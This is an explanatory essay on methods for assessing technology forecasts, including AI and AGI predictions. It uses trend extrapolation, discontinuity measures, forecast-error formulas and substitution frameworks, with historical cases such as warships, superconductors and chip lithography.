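This test shows whether a trend is fragile, but not the mechanism behind it. The 2012 paper leaves open whether Moore's law will keep carrying over to new chip technologies. If it does, the trend will continue even as the working principle changes, like the trend made up of several S-curves.

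### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish goals that people can reach through "grind" (hard work and money) from goals that need "insight" (new and unexpected ideas). They think people predict grind quite well. Video game publishers often announce release dates that are too optimistic but seldom ridiculous, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. They consider Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly regular curve.

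Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 and that was still unproved when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle such a problem. The arrival of AI could be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know what they need to prove, whereas nobody knows which insights AI requires.

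The time needed to reach a goal is easier to predict when the work is divided into many small steps, because fast and slow steps average out. Suppose one goal needs 100 steps in sequence, each taking a tenth of a year on average, and another needs a single insight that takes ten years on average. Suppose also that the chance of finishing a step, or of having the insight, is the same every day, however long people have already been trying. Both goals take ten years on average, but the 100 steps have a 90 per cent chance of taking between 8.4 and 11.7 years, while the insight has the same chance of taking between about six months and 30 years. After ten years without success, the expected wait for the insight is another ten years.

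Real projects vary more than this because their steps are not independent. A shortage of money, for example, can delay all of them at once. Forecasts of insight are also worse than the calculation suggests, because nobody knows the average wait. Armstrong and Sotala allow that the problem would be milder if any one of several insights could lead to AI, but add that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming this. With four such insights, each taking ten years on average, the average wait for the first would fall to two and a half years.

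None of this makes a forecast based on steady work more likely to be right. Armstrong and Sotala would accept one only if its author made a good case that AI needs no new insight. They find that arguments of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" often lack this step. They consider the plan to scan and simulate a brain one of the few with a convincing case. Their evidence for the contrast is mostly examples, and the 2014 paper treats it as a matter of degree.

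A recent mathematical result further blurs the contrast between insight and steady work. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an amateur researcher used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem, and the program came up with the main logical breakthrough. If more computing power can reliably produce insights, steady work will produce some of them. But solving a problem doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when it would be solved.

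Revolutionary change can come from steady work. A simulated brain would work on a different principle from existing AI programs, even if engineers could build one through years of scanning and programming. Evolutionary change, meanwhile, sometimes has to wait for new ideas, as the turbofan did for better fan blades. The mechanism entry should therefore record whether the principle is new and whether someone still has to discover something.

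### Two claims about AI side by side

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong and Sotala treat this claim as needing no rewriting, since anyone can check it. They also cite the physicist David Deutsch, whose view is the example about epistemology in the table above. Deutsch argued for it in the essay *Creative blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form.

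| Entry | Kurzweil | Deutsch |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The Turing test | Whether a program can create new explanations |
| Level | A pass | The ability that people have |
| Date | End of 2029 | None |
| Conditions | None in the prediction itself | A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory |
| Mechanism | None | A new kind of program, based on a better theory of knowledge |

Kurzweil's entries for measure and level are only as exact as his definition of the test, because Alan Turing left the test vague. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for Kurzweil's bet on the prediction with Mitchell Kapor. Three judges each chat for two hours with each of four candidates, the computer and three people, and then rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or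 beat that of at least two of the people. The judges and the human candidates must have no machine enhancement, and the computer may imitate biological neurons but not contain them.

Neither Kurzweil's prediction nor the rules specify a working principle, so he wins if any kind of program passes the test. His claim therefore cannot be classified as evolutionary or revolutionary, but it can be compared with a trend if someone collects past results from tests of similar difficulty.

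Kurzweil did propose a mechanism in his 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises. He expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of the 2020s. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that models of the brain would follow closely. He was therefore predicting that steady work would lead to software modelled on the brain, which would probably count as a new principle. A forecaster should record this prediction separately from the bet, because the bet could succeed even if the book's mechanism fails.

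Deutsch's claim can be classified by its principle. He calls the functionality of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as broadly capable as a person, "qualitatively different" from that of any other computer program. His prediction is therefore revolutionary in software but not in hardware, since he holds that an ordinary computer could run the program. The prediction cannot be compared with a trend, because he does not count progress in AI as progress in AGI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks* lists this as a point from one of his talks. The prediction also cannot be dated, because he thinks AGI may need only one more idea but cannot say when anyone will have it.

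Armstrong and Sotala's wording also differs slightly from Deutsch's essay. The theory of knowledge that Deutsch thinks AI researchers lack is largely Karl Popper's, in which people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and it was decades old by 2012. But Deutsch adds that accepting this theory would not be enough to build an AGI, so the mechanism still includes an unknown discovery.

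Kurzweil and Deutsch could both be right, because a program might pass Kurzweil's test by imitating human conversation without being able to create explanations in Deutsch's sense.

Deutsch's measure was vague in 2012, but he has since accepted a more definite one. In September 2025 he discussed AGI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at an event covered in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman described a hypothetical future model that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Armstrong and colleagues advise judging a prediction as its author originally wrote it,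 so the new test belongs in a second version of Deutsch's prediction, dated 2025.

### Mistakes in filling in the entries

A prediction can describe enormous effects without requiring a new principle, though people often assume that it does require one. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 claim that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade. That would have been a revolution in the ordinary sense, but as they report the claim, better versions of programs that already existed could fulfill it. A reader who classifies it as revolutionary will look for signs of a scientific breakthrough that may not be necessary for the prediction to come true.

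Another mistake is to change the measure after the forecaster has made the prediction. In 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) points out that this was not the test in Kurzweil's bet, and Kurzweil himself found the chatbot lacking. The measure for AGI can change in the same way. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, discusses a commentary in *Nature* which argues that AGI has already arrived because language models meet the standard we use to recognise general intelligence in people. Salvaggio objects that engineers design these models to produce the behaviour that this standard rewards. A forecast of AGI by 2026 would be correct by the commentary's standard and wrong by Deutsch's.

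Sometimes a measure turns out to be faulty. The rules of Kurzweil's bet allow changes only if the existing rules prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intention. Forecasters without such an agreement can keep the original entry and write a second prediction with the better measure.

Readers also supply mechanisms that the predictor never claimed. Kurzweil's book relied on brain research as well as faster chips for its date, but a reader can easily assume that it relied on chips alone. When students at Cambridge asked Altman in 2023 whether larger language models would achieve AGI, he said that another breakthrough would very likely be needed, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI: scaling large language models is not enough*. Someone who hears only that the head of an AI company predicts AGI may assume that he expects larger language models to achieve it.

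## Checking whether the prediction lies on the existing trend

Once a prediction has a measure, a level and a date, a forecaster can compare it with past progress on the same measure. If the past rate would produce roughly the predicted level by that date, the prediction is on the trend. If the predicted level is far higher, the forecaster has to explain what will speed progress up. The hard part is deciding how large a gap puts a prediction off the trend. The forecaster can count how many years ahead of the trend the predicted level would arrive, or compare the gap with the errors that forecasts from a trend usually make.

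### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts explains its measure of a discontinuity with an invented example. Five years ago the best performance was 600 units, and it had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have really passed, so the jump is 95 years. In general:

jump = (new level − last level) / past gain per year − years since the last level

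For a prediction, the new level and date in the formula are the predicted ones. If performance has been growing by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount, the first part of the formula becomes ln(new level / last level) divided by the yearly growth rate. In the example, a gain of two units a year on 600 is growth of a third of one per cent, so the jump comes to 81 years instead of 95.

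The size of the jump in years depends heavily on how slow the trend was. If performance had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be a jump of only five years. A figure of several centuries may therefore mean only that earlier progress was very slow.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that, because the years since the last level are subtracted, a century of no progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity. If the 600-unit record had been 100 years old, the leap to 800 would have scored zero. This makes sense for judging whether a technology is ahead of schedule, but it hides a change that would surprise anyone used to the stall.

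The calculation also doesn't account for noise, and a gain that stands out on a steady trend might be ordinary on an erratic one. AI Impacts relies on a researcher's judgement to allow for this, and calls clear departures from the trend "robust". Researchers also decide where the relevant trend begins and whether to treat it as linear or exponential, and they don't usually look for a better-fitting curve.

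The size of a jump does not show whether the measure was useful. AI Impacts estimated that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message. But Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. A ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable worked for only about a month.

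### Allowing for noise

A better test would compare the gap between prediction and trend with the usual size of forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, provide a formula for this and test it on the costs of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a shock in one year shifts the cost in every later year. Forecasters more commonly fit a line to the data, which means they treat a shock as temporary and expect the next year's cost to be back on the line.

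The same model can describe performance, with a positive drift. A forecaster takes the natural logarithm of performance in each year and works out the yearly changes. The drift is the average of the last m changes, and σ is their standard deviation. For a forecast τ years ahead, the standard error, or typical size of the forecast error, is about:

σ√(τ + τ²/m)

The τ under the root comes from future shocks. One shock has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of σ², so τ independent shocks have a variance of τσ². The other term arises because the true drift is unknown and has to be estimated by averaging m past changes. That average has a variance of σ²/m, and any error in it repeats every year of the forecast, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift adds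 more to the error than future shocks do.

The average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. AI Impacts also calculates past rates from the first and last points. This is the right method if progress is a random walk, although it looks crude compared with fitting a line.

Suppose a technology has a drift of 0.35 a year, σ of 0.2 and ten yearly changes on record. Over three years the trend adds 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 to the logarithm of performance, so performance should multiply by e^1.05, or about 2.9. The standard error in the logarithm is 0.2 × √(3 + 9/10), or about 0.395.

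One forecaster predicts a fivefold gain in those three years. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which is 0.56 above the trend, or 1.4 standard errors. Another predicts a tenfold gain. The logarithm of 10 is 2.30, which is 1.25 above the trend, or 3.2 standard errors.

Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom to turn these figures into probabilities. It gives extreme results more weight than the normal curve does, because σ is estimated from a few data points. If the trend continues, the chance of at least a fivefold gain is about one in ten. The chance of at least a tenfold gain is about one in 175, compared with one in 1,300 under the normal curve.

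The fivefold prediction is therefore optimistic but compatible with the trend. The forecaster needs some reason to expect above-average gains, but need not claim that anything fundamental will change. The tenfold prediction implies that the past record is a poor guide to the next three years, so the forecaster should explain why in the mechanism entry. Even so, someone who checks several hundred trends should expect to find a few gains with one-in-175 odds by luck alone.

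### How far to trust the formula

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted.

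They attribute the extra error to autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next. If θ is the share that carries over, the expression under the root becomes:

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. In the worked example, using this value raises the expression from 3.9 to about 6.2 and the standard error from 0.395 to about 0.50.

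| Predicted gain in three years | Standard errors above trend, simple formula | Chance of at least this gain | Standard errors, with θ = 0.63 | Chance of at least this gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1 in 175 | 2.5 | 1 in 60 |

The corrected figures are rough, because the approximation works well only with more than about 15 yearly changes. θ is also uncertain. Farmer and Lafond got only 0.25 when they estimated it from the individual technologies and averaged the results, so 0.63 may be compensating for something else the model leaves out. The correction doesn't change the conclusion about either prediction, but the tenfold one looks less extraordinary.

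A low σ may also be unreliable. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. Their straight-line fit gives a typical σ of about 0.29 for a technology with a drift of 0.35. With that value in the simple formula, the tenfold gain is only 2.2 standard errors above the trend. If a forecaster's short record covers only years with little fluctuation, σ will be too low, and the forecaster can easily mistake ordinary variation for a break.

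The hindcasts also have limits. They use only cost data, so applying the formula to speed or accuracy assumes that it works for those measures too. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which technologies to drop. However, the sample does include technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the measured errors reflect those changes.

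Some forecasters prefer Wright's law to a trend over time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The choice seldom matters much for this test. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) combines Wright's law with a random walk and tests the combined model on wind turbine costs. The forecasts tended to be too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

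Record performance may change less smoothly than cost. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used distributors' catalogues to track 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined the frontier by the best one per cent of products and counted a gain of more than about 26 per cent between observations as a substantial advance. About 78 per cent of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79 per cent of the improvement on average, partly because the windows were chosen to start with a large gain. Still, if progress comes in steps, a σ estimated from the years between steps will be much too small, and one excellent year is weak evidence that the next will be too.

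Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extremes in their cost data. When they simulated them, forecast errors grew mainly at short horizons. The formula is therefore least reliable for predicting whether next year's gain will be exceptional, which is the question people most often ask about a record.

### Why years and standard errors can disagree

The tenfold gain in the worked example is 3.2 standard errors above the trend. But by AI Impacts' measure it is a jump of only 3.6 years, because the trend alone would reach a tenfold gain in 6.6 years. AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity, which on a trend this fast would mean performance 33 times the trend level.

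Two technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data show how much the measures can differ. The cost of primary aluminium fell by about 2 per cent a year, with a σ of 0.08. The cost of transistors fell at a continuous rate of about 50 per cent a year, with a σ of 0.24. If a ten-year forecast put either technology ten years ahead of schedule, the simple formula would place the aluminium prediction about 0.7 standard errors from the trend, which is unremarkable, and the transistor prediction nearly 6 standard errors from it, which is almost incredible.

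Counting in years is useful for comparing historical events and explaining them to other people. The number of standard errors is a better guide to whether a particular prediction needs a special explanation, provided there are enough data to estimate σ.

### Choosing the curve

Both calculations depend on the forecaster having picked the right kind of curve, and the choice can decide the answer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* examines the tonnage of the largest British warships from 1637 to 1876. Tonnage is an old estimate of carrying capacity based on length and width. The report found 11 discontinuities of more than ten years when it treated tonnage as growing linearly until 1804 and exponentially afterwards, but none when it used a hyperbola.

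On this hyperbola, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. If the curve passes through the *Royal Sovereign* of 1701, which measured 1,883 tons, the expected tonnage in any later year is 1,883 multiplied by the cube root of 168 / (1869 − year).

| Year | Ship | Actual tonnage | Jump on AI Impacts' linear and exponential trends | Tonnage expected on the hyperbola |
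|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 25 years | 2,580 |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 41 years | 3,340 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 41 years | 4,040 |
| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 77 years | 5,000 |

The first three ships are each decades ahead of one curve but slightly smaller than the other predicts. Only the *Warrior* is ahead of both, and AI Impacts estimates that it was nine years ahead of the hyperbola.

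The hyperbola fits well, but it has two serious faults as a forecasting tool. AI Impacts chose it after looking at the whole record, which a forecaster in 1800 could not have done. The curve also implies ships of infinite size in 1869. As that date approaches, the test becomes less able to detect jumps, because no ship can be further ahead of the trend than the number of years remaining. When the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, 11 years remained, so the 11-year jump that AI Impacts calculates for its tonnage was the largest possible. The curve then failed, and no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899.

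Dividing the data into periods can affect the result as much as changing the curve. For the land speed record, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it fitted one straight line to all the data. When it divided the same data into periods and fitted a line to each, it found four such jumps, the largest of 25 years.

Whether a prediction appears to lie on the trend can depend on the curve and starting date, so a forecaster can repeat the test with each reasonable choice. If the results differ, the forecaster can't tell from the record whether the prediction is on the trend. Hindcasting, which fits a curve to earlier data and checks it against later data, can sometimes narrow the choice, since even a curve that fits the whole record perfectly may have been bad at predicting it.

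### Jumps and rate changes

A prediction above the trend can describe a one-time jump or a steeper slope. If a technology jumps ahead by ten years' worth of progress and the slope stays the same, it remains ten years ahead of its old schedule. If the slope doubles, the technology gains an extra year on the old schedule every year, so it is ten years ahead after one decade and thirty years ahead after three decades.

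The tenfold prediction in the worked example could describe a jump or a change in the growth rate. Performance might jump to 3.5 times the trend level and then return to the old rate of growth, or it might grow at about 2.2 times the old rate throughout. Both give a tenfold gain after three years, but after six years the jump gives a gain of about 29 times and the rate change gives 100. A prediction for only one date fits both cases, so a forecaster should ask for the predicted gain at a second date.

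Superconductors are an example of evolutionary and revolutionary change at once. These materials conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Researchers have tried to raise that temperature since 1911, when they found that mercury superconducts at 4.2 kelvin (K), or degrees above absolute zero. The accepted theory seemed to set a limit of about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 K, and the next year a related one, YBCO, did so at 93 K.

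AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the rate of progress up to 1986 as 0.41 K a year, based on a rise from 4.2 to 35 K over 75 years. YBCO then added 58 K in a single year, equal to 141 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of 140 years. AI Impacts calculates a rate of 5.7 K a year from 1986 onwards, about 14 times the earlier rate. Grace regards this as a striking case of a new technology changing the rate of progress more than producing a jump.

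How long the new rate lasted depends on whether records set under high pressure count. AI Impacts' chart runs to 2015 and ends with hydrogen sulphide, a hydride. According to *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching*, a conference abstract, hydrides have passed 200 K only at pressures above 150 gigapascals, roughly 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. At normal pressure, according to Cold Facts' *scientists break 30 year superconductivity record at normal pressure* (2026), the record stood at 133 K from 1993 until a team at the University of Houston reached 151 K.

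At normal pressure, the record rose by 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993, but by only about 0.55 K a year from 1993 to 2026, which is close to the rate before 1986. Someone in 1993 who assumed the recent pace would last would have expected 151 K by 1995. The Houston result came about 11 years earlier than a trend of 0.41 K a year would predict, and about 30 years later than a trend of 5.7 K a year would predict.

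Forecasters therefore need to wait before they declare a rate change, though it is hard to say how long. AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend at the third point, after two unexpectedly large gains in a row. This rule would have treated the superconductor burst as a new trend, and it can also be slow to recognize one. In the land speed record, the first jet-powered car was not a discontinuity, but soon afterwards the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year.

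A more formal method is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and estimate its date from the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a score that combines results from many tests of AI models. The slope for the leading models rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year, with the break in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold. When they ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

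### Predictions on the trend that need a new technology

A prediction can pass every version of this test and still depend on a new technology family, as in the earlier table of three overlapping S-curves and in the real case of warships. The *Warrior* was one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, and AI Impacts thinks iron probably made its size possible. The *Mersey*, an unusually long wooden frigate of 1858, was smaller and already at about the limit of what wood could bear. Someone who extended the hyperbola in 1850 would have been roughly right about the size of warships in 1860, but wooden hulls could not have reached that size. For the ship as a whole, this is still an evolutionary prediction, with a note that the hull has to change.

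When transatlantic cables went from copper to optical fibre, the whole system began to work on a different principle, yet bandwidth stayed close to its trend. An engineer who predicted in 1970 that the trend would continue would have been predicting a revolutionary change, perhaps without realising it.

Like the Burj Khalifa, the Paris Gun set a record far above the trend without needing a new principle. The Germans built it in the First World War, and it fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knows of was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and served mainly to frighten Parisians.

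The test can also miss a rival technology that is improving fast but cannot yet do the task. Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already reach about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it could not fly nearly far enough. Aircraft then improved in both speed and range. The first to fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, a speed that ships would have taken more than another century to reach on their existing trend. Forecasters could have seen this coming from the records of aircraft speed and range, but not from the record of liner speeds.

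## Judging whether the present technology can get there or will be replaced

After checking a prediction against the trend, a forecaster can compare the predicted level with the limits of the present technology family, then judge whether a rival is likely to take over first.

### Physical, practical and assumed limits

A physical limit follows from a law of nature or the properties of a material. A practical limit is the best performance engineers can achieve with known methods at a cost customers will accept. An assumed limit is a figure that engineers plan around, whether or not anyone has shown that progress must stop there.

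The machines that print circuits on silicon chips provide an example of each. In this process, called lithography, light shines through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. Finer detail lets manufacturers fit more circuits on a chip. Two management scholars, Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, use the standard formula for resolution, the size of the smallest detail a machine can print:

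resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k₁ depends on the mask and the resist.

In air, NA cannot exceed 1, and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure. These physical limits prevent light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, or billionths of a metre) from printing such lines narrower than about 48 nm. By 2005, according to Adner and Kapoor, the physical limits of the lens, mask and resist materials had also left these machines little room to improve. Manufacturers then put water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an NA above 1. Even a physical limit applies only to a particular arrangement, so a forecaster who cites one needs to state the arrangement.

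The projection machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very difficult to raise the numerical aperture (NA) above 0.167. Optics allows a value six times as high, so the limit was a practical one, set by the difficulty of designing and making the mirrors.

In its 1991 roadmap, the chip industry assumed that machines using 248 nm light could print details no finer than 250 nm, which they were due to reach by 1996. It lowered this limit to 150 nm in the 1997 roadmap and to 130 nm in the 1999 roadmap, and the machines reached 130 nm in 2001. By the formula above, the physical limit for evenly spaced lines was 62 nm, about a quarter of the 1991 figure. The planners had chosen 250 nm because they expected machines using 193 nm light to take over at that point. When those machines ran late, the industry moved research money back to the 248 nm machines.

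Suppose in 1991 one forecaster had predicted 150 nm detail from 248 nm light and another 40 nm lines from a single exposure in air. The 150 nm prediction went beyond only the assumed limit, and it came true. The 40 nm prediction went beyond the physical limit, so it could come true only with different light or a different arrangement. When a prediction goes beyond a practical limit, the mechanism entry should name the obstacle engineers would have to remove. When it goes beyond an assumed limit, the forecaster should find out who set it and why.

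### Why a plateau is weak evidence

A plateau in performance may not mean that a technology has reached its physical limit, though forecasters who don't know the limit may read it that way. *Identifying the mode and impact of technological substitutions* (Marr, McMahon and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2005 study in which Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis concluded that performance tends to move in steps, with long flat periods between abrupt jumps, and that a single S-curve describes it less well.

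As Marr and colleagues describe the method, a flat period counted as a plateau if it lasted longer than the period of growth before it and the jump in the following year was almost double the gain made during the whole plateau. This rule picks out only plateaus that ended in a jump, so the finding shows that a technology can recover after a long stall, but not how often stalled technologies do. A forecaster in the middle of a plateau can't fully apply the rule, because it depends on what happens afterward.

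Marr and colleagues list several reasons, besides a final limit, why a technology's performance may plateau. Engineers may have met a hard technical problem. There may also be less money for research because sales have slowed, whether from a saturated market, changed regulations or a new competitor. A plateau is therefore stronger evidence of a limit if research spending has stayed high throughout. If spending fell first, the plateau may only reflect the lack of money.

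### Adner's two questions

Even when an old technology nears its limits, it won't be replaced until a new one is ready. Adner and Kapoor developed a framework for assessing both how much the old technology can still improve and what obstacles the new one still faces.

The answers to both questions depend on more than the product. However well an electric car is built, its owner needs somewhere to charge it. Adner and Kapoor call things like charging stations complements, because the user has to combine them with the product. Missing complements can hold back a new technology, and better complements can keep an old one in use for longer. Petrol cars, for example, benefited from cleaner fuels as well as better engines.

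Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on ten contests between a dominant type of lithography machine and a new one, from 1972 to 2009. They interviewed 32 industry experts and collected sales data and technical specifications. In every case the new machine could print finer detail when it first went on sale, and customers wanted finer detail. Three of the new types still never took off, so predicting quick replacement from performance alone would have been wrong in those cases. The times in the table run from a new machine's first sale to the year its market share overtook the old machine's.

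| Room left in the old technology | Obstacles facing the new one | Adner and Kapoor's name | Expected timing | What happened in lithography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Few | Creative destruction | Fast replacement | Four cases, three years on average |
| Much | Few | Robust coexistence | Long competition, then replacement | One case, seven years |
| Little | Many | Resilience illusion | Long delay, then fast replacement | Two cases, neither of which ended in replacement |
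| Much | Many | Robust resilience | Slowest replacement | Three cases, over 11 years on average, with one still not complete |

The Mack Institute's *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an everyday example of creative destruction: inkjet printers replacing dot matrix printers.

In the seven-year case, improvements to the old technology delayed its replacement. Nikon began selling a machine called the I-line in 1985, which could use existing types of mask and resist. Its rival Canon put larger lenses in the older G-line machine, which kept improving for another six years. The I-line won a large share of the market only after the G-line could improve no further.

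Lithography machines using 248 nm light went on sale in 1988 and took 11 years to become dominant. They needed a new kind of resist. The number of conference papers on this problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number fell. Meanwhile, an improved mask had refined the resolution of competing I-line machines from 500 nm to 350 nm, so the new machines faced stronger competition than at launch.

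In the two cases of resilience illusion, the projection machine competed with machines using electron beams and X-rays. Projection had little room to improve, but both rivals lacked suitable resists, and X-ray machines also lacked suitable masks. Before anyone solved these problems, the G-line arrived, faced few obstacles, and quickly replaced projection. An old technology can therefore be close to replacement even when its most closely watched rival fails.

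All ten cases fit the framework reasonably well, but Adner and Kapoor had information that a forecaster would lack. They measured how much room for improvement an old machine had left by how much it later improved. They measured the obstacles facing a new machine by counting trade journal articles about mask and resist problems, including articles from the first five years after launch. Any machine with more than the average of 4.6 articles counted as facing many obstacles. Their experts agreed with the resulting categories, but the experts also knew how the cases had turned out.

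Eight of the ten new machines used light to print the pattern, so most of these contests were evolutionary changes at the level of lithography as a whole. The electron-beam and X-ray machines departed furthest from the existing method, and neither replaced anything. Because there are only two such cases, the framework's timings may not apply to revolutionary change.

Adner and Kapoor's framework is better at ruling out a replacement in a given period than at predicting its date, which they do not claim to do accurately. Their example is the hydrogen fuel cell, which cannot threaten the petrol engine until drivers can buy hydrogen easily. They expected the supply network to take decades to build, so they could rule out an early replacement without knowing when the fuel cell itself would be ready.

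### Reactive and presumptive substitution

Marr and colleagues simplify the framework by keeping only the question about the old technology. In a reactive substitution, the old technology has stopped improving when the new one appears. In a presumptive substitution, the old technology is still improving, and people develop the new one because they have scientific reasons to expect more from it. The term "presumptive" comes from Constant's "presumptive anomaly".

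Marr and colleagues' examples of presumptive change include the moves from piston engines to jets, from vacuum tubes to transistors, and from fossil fuels to nuclear power. They classify the replacement of dot matrix printers by inkjet and laser printers as reactive. Calling the move to jets presumptive fits the steady gains in piston-engine power, but it fits wartime Germany less well if Giffard is right that the country had failed to develop faster piston-engined aircraft.

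The label also depends on the task. Marr and colleagues call the change from metal wires to optical fibre reactive for data transfer in general but presumptive for undersea cables, although the working principle changed in the same way in both cases.

Marr's doctoral thesis, *Identifying the mode and impact of technological substitutions* (2018), suggests that stagnation may signal a rapid change, whereas a leap based on scientific foresight may need longer development. The lithography cases only partly support this. When the old machine had little room left to improve, replacement took about three years if the new one faced few obstacles, but the electron-beam and X-ray machines never replaced the old ones. A forecaster therefore can't conclude that a substitution will be quick just because it would be a response to stagnation.

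### Identifying the type from early patents

Marr and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use patent records to identify the type of substitution while the new technology was still young. They chose 23 technologies with well-documented histories and used the literature to label each one reactive or presumptive. Three had no patent data from their early years, which left 20, including the turbojet, the laser printer and wind power.

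They divided each technology's life into emergence, growth, maturity and saturation, and based the classification on the emergence phase. For the turbojet, this phase ended in 1939. They used a patent database to calculate ten indicators for each year, such as the number of references the patents cited.

The analysis had three stages:

1. **Clustering.** Ten indicators can form 1,023 different combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured how closely every pair of technologies matched, using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that similar curves line up. A program then sorted the technologies into two groups without using the labels. The researchers kept the combinations whose groups matched the labels so well that chance would produce the match less than 5 per cent of the time.
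2. **Cross-validation.** They removed one technology, formed two groups from the other 19, and assigned the missing one to the group whose most central member it resembled more. They repeated this for all 20 technologies. The best four combinations were wrong about one time in ten, or for two technologies out of 20. All four included the number of cited references and the number of patent owners that were not companies, such as universities.
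3. **Functional regression.** This method treats a technology's whole curve as a single piece of data. It gives each indicator a weight that varies over the emergence phase, multiplies the curve by the weights and adds up the results to predict a label. Using the two indicators just mentioned, it gave the right label for 19 of the 20 technologies.

The 19 correct labels are a weak guide to accuracy on new cases, because the researchers fitted the regression to the same 20 technologies and the model was flexible for so small a sample, with the equivalent of about eight adjustable parameters. The cross-validation result of 18 correct out of 20 is more informative, but it is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 68 and 99 per cent.

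Even that range is too favourable, because the researchers tried 1,023 combinations and reported the best. If patents contained no information about the type of substitution, up to about 51 combinations would still be expected to pass a 5 per cent test. When the researchers shuffled the labels 1,000 times, the regression rarely fitted the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. But they had already used the real labels to choose the two indicators, and the shuffling does not correct for that choice.

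Another problem with the sample is that a model could do well on it by distinguishing power stations from lamps and printers, without detecting anything about substitution. Seven of the 20 technologies generate electricity, and Marr and colleagues treat nuclear and renewable power as presumptive replacements for fossil fuels. Another eight are lamps and printers, and all the lamps and printers in their published list of examples are reactive. Marr and colleagues acknowledge that their results may fit the industries they studied better than technology in general.

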